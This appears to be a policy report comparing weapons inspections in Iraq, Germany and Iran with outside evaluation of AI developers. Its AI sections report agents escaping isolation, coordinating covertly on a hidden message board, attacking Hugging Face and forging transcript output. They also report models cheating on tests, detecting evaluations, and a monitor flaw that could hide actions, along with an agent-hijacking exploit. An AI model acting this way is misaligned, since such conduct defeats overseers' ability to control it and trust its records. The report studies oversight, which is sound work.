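*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of the same captured records, puts more weight on another fear, that sanctions would continue whatever Iraq did. In August 1991 Saddam complained to advisers that he had given up his missiles and other weapons without receiving even a piece of bread in return. After Kamel's defection, Iraq left boxes of weapons documents at his chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. Western analysts took this as proof of how well Iraq could deceive them, but the CIA later judged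 it a genuine attempt to come clean. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that Iraq could end sanctions by giving up its weapons. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or without them.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a related problem, in which sanctions were unlikely to be lifted whether Iraq admitted more or kept denying. Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials, some of whom feared that he would punish them for disclosures he had authorised. This could explain why some declarations were confused and incomplete, even if the leadership had not planned it.

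After the 2003 invasion, many people thought Saddam had wanted Iran and his domestic enemies to believe he still had weapons. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new support for this in the records, and Coe and Vaynman also reject it.

Fear for the regime best explains where Iraq obstructed inspectors in 1996–1998. It is a weaker explanation for the years before 1995, when Iraq was hiding a biological weapons programme, nuclear documents and uranium centrifuge parts. Despair over sanctions better explains when Iraq gave up on cooperation. The two motives also reinforced each other, because Iraqi leaders saw the search of palaces after 1995 as proof that the weapons issue was a pretext for regime change. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts that American demands threatened the regime too much for Iraq to comply, especially from 1998.

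Inspections that carried no risk of spying would still have brought Iraq little if sanctions were going to stay. Coe and Vaynman therefore go too far when they write that, without the danger from spying, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their argument holds only if the United States also promised to reward compliance, and by 1997 it was publicly refusing to make that promise.

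American analysts made the problem worse by misreading Iraq's behaviour. In a 2006 review, the CIA faulted them for not considering how events looked to "a paranoid dictatorship", the National Security Archive reports. Passages from the review in TIME describe how Iraq's clumsy but genuine moves towards openness seemed to confirm that it was hiding something. It is hard to tell from outside whether a government is obstructing inspectors to protect a weapon or to protect its president.

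### Allied officers in Germany, 1920–1927

After the First World War, the victors wrote the rules for inspecting Germany and did not try to separate verification from intelligence. The Treaty of Versailles created Allied control commissions, the largest of which supervised the German army. Charles Nollet, a French general, led its several hundred officers, who could go anywhere in Germany at German expense. The officers belonged to the armies that would have to fight if Germany rearmed, so their governments could get military intelligence from the commission without infiltrating it.

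German companies also feared for their trade secrets. Article 172 of the treaty required Germany to disclose how it had made explosives and poison gas during the war. The companies that had made them also produced dyes, medicines and fertiliser, often with related processes, and they accused Allied inspectors of helping foreign competitors. The accusation was plausible, but German officials had a reason to exaggerate, because complaints of espionage gave them a respectable excuse for keeping inspectors away from hidden arms.

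Germany could obstruct the officers but not expel them. It largely stopped cooperating after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, and full inspections resumed only in 1924. Coe and Vaynman show that as the Allies withdrew their supervision, British officials worried that they would no longer see whether Germany complied. The commission never had access to the Soviet Union, where the German army began secretly training pilots in the 1920s.

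### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran was accusing the IAEA of helping its enemies long before the 2025 war. In January 2012, after a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant, an Iranian diplomat at the UN said the killers might have used information from IAEA interviews with scientists. That August, an explosion cut the power lines to the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran's nuclear chief, Fereydoun Abbasi, said inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next morning, and suggested that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. The timing could have been a coincidence, because unannounced visits are a normal part of the agency's work.

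In June 2025 Iran's intelligence ministry said it had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli documents. Iranian media published some of them and said they showed that Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), had coordinated with Israel and that the agency had passed on the names of scientists who were later killed. On 12 June the IAEA's governing board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, bombing nuclear sites and killing several leading scientists, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June.

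Iranian officials said the agency's latest report had prepared the way for the attack. Grossi denied this and said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. In July Iran suspended cooperation by law, and the inspectors left. An Iranian member of parliament claimed that officials had found spy chips in inspectors' shoes, but Iran produced no public evidence. Iran and the agency agreed in September on steps to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November after the agency's board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium. The agency had estimated that when the war began, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. It could no longer verify where that material was.

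Part of Iran's claim is that the agency's reports helped Israel, which is likely true in a limited sense. The reports go to member states, including Israel, and journalists often obtain them within hours. They describe how many centrifuges are running and where, which is useful to an attacker even if every inspector follows the rules.

The other allegation is that agency staff secretly gave Israel names or other confidential information. The public evidence for this is weak. Iran has not let independent experts examine the originals of its Israeli documents. Israel also had other sources: its agents stole much of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and UN sanctions lists had named some scientists years earlier. Still, an agency with inspectors from many countries cannot be sure that none of them reports to an intelligence service.

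A better-documented leak helped Iran, which had complained about the IAEA's secrecy for years. In 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the 2000s and used them to prepare its answers to inspectors. Grossi confirmed in June 2025 that Iran had held documents belonging to the agency.

### American complaints about Open Skies

American officials complained that Russia used observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty to gather intelligence, which the treaty's rules allowed. In 2016 Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded US nuclear forces, told Congress that the treaty had become a critical part of Russia's intelligence collection against the United States. Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said digital processing let Russia learn a great deal about infrastructure, ports and bases. In August 2017 a Russian aircraft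 photographed Washington and flew near President Trump's golf club in New Jersey while he was staying there. When the Trump administration announced in May 2020 that it would withdraw from the treaty, it said Russia appeared to be using the pictures to choose targets for precision weapons.

American officials knew what the flights had photographed but not what Russian analysts did with the pictures, and they published no evidence that Russia had used any of them to compile a target list. By then, commercial satellite companies sold images that were almost as sharp. The United States had also made roughly 200 flights over Russia, compared with roughly 70 Russian flights over the United States.

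The administration separately accused Russia of breaking the treaty by restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Those restrictions were easier to prove, and they probably mattered more to allies, most of whom wanted the treaty to continue.

### Conditions that made misuse easier

| Case | Who the inspectors were | Dependence on national agencies | Could the inspected state leave? |
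|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM in Iraq | Experts mostly on loan from governments, some of them hostile to Iraq | Heavy, for people, equipment and analysis | Only at the risk of force and with sanctions still in place |
| Allied commission in Germany | Officers of the victorious armies | Complete | No |
| IAEA in Iran | International civil servants | Moderate, mainly for tips | Yes, in law, but at the risk of sanctions or attack |
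| Russian Open Skies flights | Russian crews with American escorts | Complete | Yes, with six months' notice |

UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, but this did little to protect Iraq from spying, because UNSCOM depended on a government hostile to Iraq for the equipment and for the computers that processed the recordings. The change in 1998 suggests that who controls the raw data matters more than who employs the inspectors. The IAEA also receives intelligence from governments, but its own staff carry out the inspections, and its laboratories and an approved international network analyse the samples. This gives an intelligence service fewer chances to spy, though it could still recruit an inspector.

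An inspected state's right to leave gives the inspecting side something to lose. Iraq formally had that right, but leaving meant continued sanctions and possibly bombing, as it did in 1998. The United States had little reason to protect a long-term relationship with a government it wanted to remove. American and Soviet teams under the INF Treaty also included people with intelligence backgrounds, but each government had inspectors in the other's country and could retaliate. Iraq and Germany could not retaliate this way because they had no inspectors in the United States or France.

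These comparisons rest on four cases, and several conditions occurred together. In Iraq, dependence on American equipment, a hostile American policy and the lack of a safe exit all made abuse more likely, so this case alone can't show how much less abuse there would have been if UNSCOM had owned its scanners.

### Why exposed cases do not give a rate

Spying that works usually stays secret, so the number of known cases does not show how often governments misused inspections unless there is also an estimate of how often misuse comes to light. For example, if governments had misused 10 of 20 inspection systems and one misused system in ten became known, the public would hear of one case. It would also hear of one case if governments had misused only one system and misuse always became known.

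The chance that spying is exposed also depends on the type of inspectorate. UN officials, an angry former inspector and American officials all talked to journalists about UNSCOM, and they had different loyalties and quarrels. When parties inspect each other, each national team reports to a single government and has fewer people with a reason to talk. International inspectorates may therefore look worse simply because more of their failures become public.

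Accusations are just as hard to count. A government that wants to hide weapons or get a better bargain has a reason to call inspectors spies, but the charge may still be true. Saddam Hussein called UN inspectors American agents for years before 1999, and most Western governments treated this as propaganda until American officials admitted that part of it was true.

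## What outside evaluators learn inside AI developers

Unlike Iraq, AI developers can usually choose their inspectors and decide what they see, because nearly all outside evaluation of their models still depends on agreements that the developers are free to refuse. Some evaluators have had a few days with a finished model, and others have worked inside the company for weeks. Evaluators with more access can check more of a developer's claims, but they also learn more that they could tell a rival.

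| Access | What an evaluator can check | What else comes into view |
|---|---|---|
| A finished model | How the model behaves in tests | Before release, the model's abilities and the likely release date |
| The model without its safeguards | What it could do for an attacker | Dangerous abilities and ways to break into the product |
| Logs and interviews | What happened in an incident and why | Raw reasoning, unreleased models and internal systems |
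| Near-employee access | Whether training and monitoring work as the developer claims | Source code, training methods and plans |

### Testing a finished model

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company tested through the interface that paying customers use, and relaxed some filters on its own models that would have blocked the other's tests. Neither saw the other's weights, training data or code.

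Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic's Claude models did well at keeping hidden instructions secret but did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's rules. Claude models often declined to answer factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more errors. Each company learned about weaknesses that its own tests might have missed. Two direct competitors could do this safely because the access was so limited. Any customer could have run most of the same tests, and the companies published the results.

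Even a public model can be useful to a competitor. In August 2025 WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had used Claude's coding tools in breach of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic's Claude to improve Gemini AI* reported that Google's contractors had also scored Gemini's answers against Claude's. Google said it compared the models but did not train Gemini on Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. But a competitor can use the same answers to test safety or to improve its own product, and Anthropic cannot see which it does.

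Evaluators often get little time with a model before its release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, five business days with its flagship model, Astra, but SecureBio got four. Evaluators often need at least 20, according to a voluntary evaluation standard cited in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Even with more time, evaluators might not be able to tell whether a model that behaves well in a test is safe or has recognised the test. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can reliably tell tests from real use, and some reason about how to respond strategically.

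Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that any arrangement has to protect both sides. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only after OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check.

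### Testing with the safeguards off

Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block dangerous answers. An evaluator who tests the public version can learn how well these defences work, but needs a version without them to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them.

Evaluators also test the defences. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the system worked. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control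 the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

This kind of test can prove that a product is insecure, and the developer can then repair it. Until that happens, the evaluator has a working method for breaking into customers' accounts, which an intelligence service would value more than a benchmark score.

Some developers also show evaluators a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and found cheating by the model in many tests. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether the test results were misleading. A checklist reveals much less than internal documents would, but METR had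 to take OpenAI's answers on trust.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of the agents found they could leave messages in a shared software store, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to find out what the agents had done and why.

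The researchers describe their access in detail in a public report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They read more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

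#### Checking whether the records were complete

The investigators could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They told OpenAI that this set was incomplete. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

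The fuller set changed their understanding of events. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but it turned out to be the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

To estimate what was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. Other evaluators could use this method, because a developer that removed transcripts would also have to remove the matching messages to hide the gap.

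But the agents had falsified some of the records. At least 96 transcripts contained fake output that made a command appear to have produced a result it had not. The investigators saw only small trials of this technique but could not rule out better-hidden ones. Comparing the transcripts with a copy the developer had sealed earlier would not expose this forgery, because the record was already false when the computer saved it.

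#### What they could not check

The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The agreement also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned repairs were adequate, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were outside the agreed period.

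The amount of material also limited the investigation. A person reading 300 tokens (fragments of words) a minute would need more than a century of working time to read all 1,300 transcripts if each contained three million tokens. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they found less reliable than human researchers. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered some of the agents in the attack.

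METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The investigators could not have analysed the transcripts in six days without it.

#### What OpenAI wanted to keep secret

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators said that, apart from redactions they described in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30. It also removed figures on the transcripts and part of an agent's name, citing intellectual property.

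Raw reasoning is commercially sensitive because a competitor with enough of it could train a model to imitate it. Thirty short passages would not help a competitor much, but the investigators had read far more, and they had also learned how OpenAI's test system worked and where it had failed.

Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that they had worried the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. Accident investigators face less of this pressure because Annex 13 gives states a right to take part even if the host disliked the last report.

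### Working inside the company

During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI was also trying out a deeper form of access. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and their company-issued devices never left the premises.

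CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a short summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI removed from the summary.

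This secrecy is partly reasonable because a full list of vulnerabilities would show an agent or hacker how to escape detection. But readers could not tell whether OpenAI had removed an embarrassing conclusion or instructions for an attack.

#### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators desks and badges at the company and access to its training and safety procedures. They would be free to publish their main findings and say what access they had been refused (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

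Anthropic has since admitted METR with near-employee access. The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November are narrower.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, a safety research organisation | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI selects which staff they may speak to and may withhold information for security or to protect trade secrets |
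| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring still needs an agreement |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally | Monitor training and help to correct unwanted behaviour | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

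*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding good results. It is an important place to look for bad behaviour because the model may earn rewards by cheating.

The material that OpenAI may show the four assessors includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and model *checkpoints*, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But each assessor receives only what it and OpenAI agree its task requires. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In many cases OpenAI also approves each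 member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish important information from an employee interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. This guards against publishing office rumours. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. But Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved, so the rule does little for someone who fears the company's reaction.

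Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An inspector sent by a rival state would probably check that first.

### Apollo's case for looking at the training run

Apollo has argued for deeper access since before it signed its agreement with OpenAI. Its main concern is *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers do not share.

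According to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), testers can miss a scheming model only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning does not reveal what it would do in other situations. Training could produce both conditions. Suppose a half-trained model writes that it will please its graders now and follow its own goals later. If the developer then trains it on more agreeable reasoning, the model may give up the plan, or it may only stop writing it down. A tester who sees only the finished model cannot easily tell which happened, but an earlier checkpoint and the record of that training might show it.

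Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment. In *checkpoint evaluations*, outsiders test copies of the model saved during training. *Data inspections* cover the material and rewards that shaped the model. In *process reviews*, the developer records each problem it noticed and what it changed in response. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to find during training. It also plans to do these assessments itself, so it benefits if developers accept its argument.

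#### Which secrets each assessment exposes

A rival would need a large amount of a model's training data or raw reasoning to copy its abilities, so a developer could protect this material by having evaluators work on its computers and limiting how much data can leave. Training methods are harder to protect because an evaluator can remember them, and Apollo concedes that the usual safeguard is a confidentiality agreement.

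Developers could start with an old training run, whose methods are less valuable, or share only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. Evaluators could also write instructions for an AI grader, which the developer would run on the data, returning only the scores. But the evaluators would almost certainly need to see some raw data to improve the instructions.

Apollo expects process reviews to pose much less risk to secrecy than data inspections. That seems optimistic, because a list of what went wrong in training and which remedies worked is short, easy to remember and useful to anyone about to train a similar model.

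#### Testing stated claims

In its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo needs training data and reward records to test the first claim, and records of OpenAI's everyday use of its models to test the third.

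A stated claim gives the developer a reason to hand over the relevant evidence and hold back the rest. It also makes clear what evidence would show it to be false. For example, one confirmed attempt at subversion would disprove the claim that models have made none. Proving that claim is harder, because monitors that find no attempts may have missed them.

The developer also influences which claims get tested. In October METR proposed a broader survey of the worst ways a developer's agents might behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's agreed task is narrower. Both approaches are useful, but a survey could cover behaviour that the developer hasn't thought to make claims about. Before July, for example, OpenAI would hardly have thought to claim that its agents would never organise hundreds of others on a hidden message board.

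### The developers' case for confidentiality

Developers fear that evaluators could take what they learn to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI had both raised this concern in negotiations by early October, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators inside one company from working at another at the same time.

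The companies also sought strict control over what evaluators published. A third person told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can be what shows how risky a model is. For example, a training method that encourages cheating may also be why a model performs so well, and an evaluator who explained the risk fully would have to describe the method.

By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, and it told Reuters that it kept the right to approve only reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could say whether OpenAI had made major redactions.

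The fear that secrets will reach competitors through evaluators is a good reason to restrict what evaluators can copy and perhaps where they work next. It is a weaker reason to let the company control their reports, because an evaluator who wanted to help a rival could do so in a private conversation. Control over publication does stop honest evaluators from revealing a secret by mistake, but a right to remove specific technical details would do the same without giving the company a veto over the conclusions.

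The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts that outsiders can catch problems internal teams miss, but says outsiders cannot replace those teams, who know their systems much better. If so, an evaluator with only a few weeks needs help from employees more than it needs files.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A company spokesperson told CNBC that they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said the reason was their contacts with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

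All three had been closely involved in the METR report on the Hugging Face attack, according to Mowshowitz. Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he had seen evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access like an employee's. He also said former colleagues were afraid the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators.

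Both versions could be true, since the researchers may have broken a rule by giving evaluators information they thought the evaluators needed. OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was a trade secret, evidence of danger or both.

Since January 2026, California law has forbidden large AI developers to punish safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators. An employee could therefore have more legal protection when reporting a danger to the government than when explaining it to an evaluator invited by the company.

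### How a rival could benefit

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR test their internal models and see non-public evidence about their safeguards. METR gave each company a private report. According to METR, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence was disclosed, but none had editorial control.

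An evaluator that works with several developers can tell a fault in one company's model from a problem the whole industry shares. METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to complete them (*June 2026 Progress Report*, 2026). A single developer's records could not have shown how common this was.

When the same few people evaluate several competitors' unreleased models, they could reveal one developer's information to another without meaning to. For example, an evaluator who asks one developer whether it has checked for an unusual fault hints that another developer found it. Apollo tries to reduce such risks by sharing sensitive information with as few people as practical and excluding staff who have a financial interest in the company under evaluation.

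#### When a competitor buys a shared contractor

A neutral contractor can quickly stop being neutral, as Scale AI did. It supplied training data to several leading developers. In February 2025 it also became the first independent evaluator for the US government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), according to its announcement, *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Four months later Meta bought 49% of the company and hired its chief executive.

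OpenAI and Google then reportedly began winding down their work with Scale. In TIME's *How Meta's $14 Billion Deal Upended the AI Data Industry*, the head of a competing data company said that developers do not want their rivals to learn which data they use. There was no public evidence that Scale had given Meta any customer information. Customers left because Meta could now more easily ask Scale for it, and they could not take back what Scale's staff already knew.

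A developer could buy an evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A developer that bought an evaluator would also be hiring people who knew the secrets of any competitors the evaluator had worked with. Contracts could require the evaluator to return or destroy each client's data before a sale, but they could not erase what the staff remembered.

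#### Small field, shared offices

NPR reports that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, and their experts have often worked with or for AI companies. METR shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and has disclosed that people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It now has a conflict-of-interest policy.

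Evaluators also change jobs. California does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor, so a developer there could not easily keep an evaluator from joining a rival. It could sue if the evaluator used or disclosed trade secrets, but it would first have to find out. Proving that an evaluator copied files is easier than proving that they suggested an idea from memory to their new employer.

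Financial ties cause a different problem, because an evaluator that relies on a developer for money or access has a reason to be lenient with it. But the evaluator also has a strong reason to keep the developer's secrets. METR has said that its use of unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on friendly terms with AI companies, though it takes no other payment from them. METR can now more easily afford to stay independent. CNBC reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Anthropic says the money for evaluations should eventually come from governments or a shared fund.

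#### Competition law

Competition law also restricts what an evaluator may pass between rivals. In the United States and the European Union, competitors can break the law by exchanging commercially sensitive information through a third party. An evaluator that told one developer when another planned to release a model, or what it would charge, could expose all three to an investigation. Sharing safety findings carries less risk, especially once they are public.

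It is not very clear which exchanges of information between competitors antitrust law allows. In 2023 the US Justice Department withdrew guidance that had treated some exchanges as safe if a third party managed them and the data were more than three months old. Cautious lawyers may therefore tell evaluators to keep all information about each client separate. This protects secrets but could delay a warning to one developer about a danger an evaluator found at another.

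#### Evaluators that belong to governments

Government evaluators have fewer reasons to help a company but more reasons to help a state. CAISI tests American developers' models under voluntary agreements. It must also assess foreign AI systems and international competition, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It leads a group on national security testing that includes the National Security Agency, which ran the automatic listening system in Baghdad.

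An American company may see CAISI's place in the US government as a benefit, since CAISI has classified knowledge that private evaluators lack. A Chinese developer would be unwise to give CAISI the access that American companies do. The UK's AI Security Institute is in a more awkward position because it also tests American companies' models, and Britain has its own AI industry. OpenAI describes its work with both institutes as collaboration with allied governments, which will be accurate only as long as the alliance lasts.

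#### Whether any evaluator has leaked

No public account appears to document an evaluator passing a developer's secrets to a rival. Reuters described companies' fears of such leaks but gave no example. The closest known case involved artists to whom OpenAI had given early access to Sora, its unreleased video generator. In November 2024, they put a working link to it online to protest what they called unpaid testing. The public could use Sora for about three hours before OpenAI suspended access, but the artists had no weights or training methods to reveal.

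Employees are a better-documented source of leaks than outside evaluators. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A developer already trusts thousands of employees with some of its secrets, so a few evaluators may add little to the total risk.

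The clean record of evaluators is weak evidence that they keep developers' secrets, because deep access is recent and few people have had it. A leaked document might turn up in court, but an idea an evaluator mentioned to a friend at another company would probably leave no trace.

### Access that the law can compel

The European Commission is harder for a developer to turn away than METR or Apollo, which currently need the developer's permission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer complies, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its interface or other technical means, including access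 to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's power is separate from the evaluations that companies arrange themselves. According to NPR, the Act recommends but does not require that large developers hire outside evaluators.

Article 78 requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it, so a developer has to trust people it did not choose.

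For American companies, this is the closest thing so far to inspection by a foreign government. The Commission is not a rival developer or an intelligence agency, but the EU wants its own AI companies to catch up with American ones. The Commission's experts must be independent of AI developers while they serve but could join one later.

Illinois's audit law could also expose audits to competitors once a public authority has a copy. The state's freedom of information law exempts trade secrets when a company has identified them as confidential and disclosure would harm its business, but an official or a court still has to decide whether a description of a safety failure counts as a trade secret. If they decide it does not, anyone can read it, including competitors.

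## How one state could inspect another's AI, and what it would learn

No state inspects a rival's AI development, so the evidence on how one could consists of design studies. These studies set out procedures but cannot show how a hostile host would behave.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI safety but have not publicly discussed inspections. China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The first session took place in September during trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the two sides agreed to meet again in November and to open a channel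 for warnings about AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

On 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said officials had held technical-level conversations but had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a formal November round of talks.

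Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the meeting mentions such an agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

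The incident channel is also unfinished. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allowed.

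Some Americans want to use the talks to prepare for inspections anyway. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI developers asked the US government to help build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### What a rival can learn without entering

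An inspection costs the host only what the visitor could not have found out otherwise, and rivals can already find out a good deal.

Large data centres are hard to hide. Commercial satellite images show their cooling units and deliveries of equipment, and Wasil and colleagues think infrared images are particularly promising because working chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. An analyst who knows a site's power supply and cooling can estimate roughly how many chips it holds. Planning records, company accounts and the trade press often add detail about American sites.

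Trade records help a state count a rival's chips. The United States licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China is allowed to buy, so Bessent could say in November that there had been a "paucity of orders". But licences do not cover smuggled chips or those China makes itself, and they will cover a smaller share of China's chips as domestic ones replace imports.

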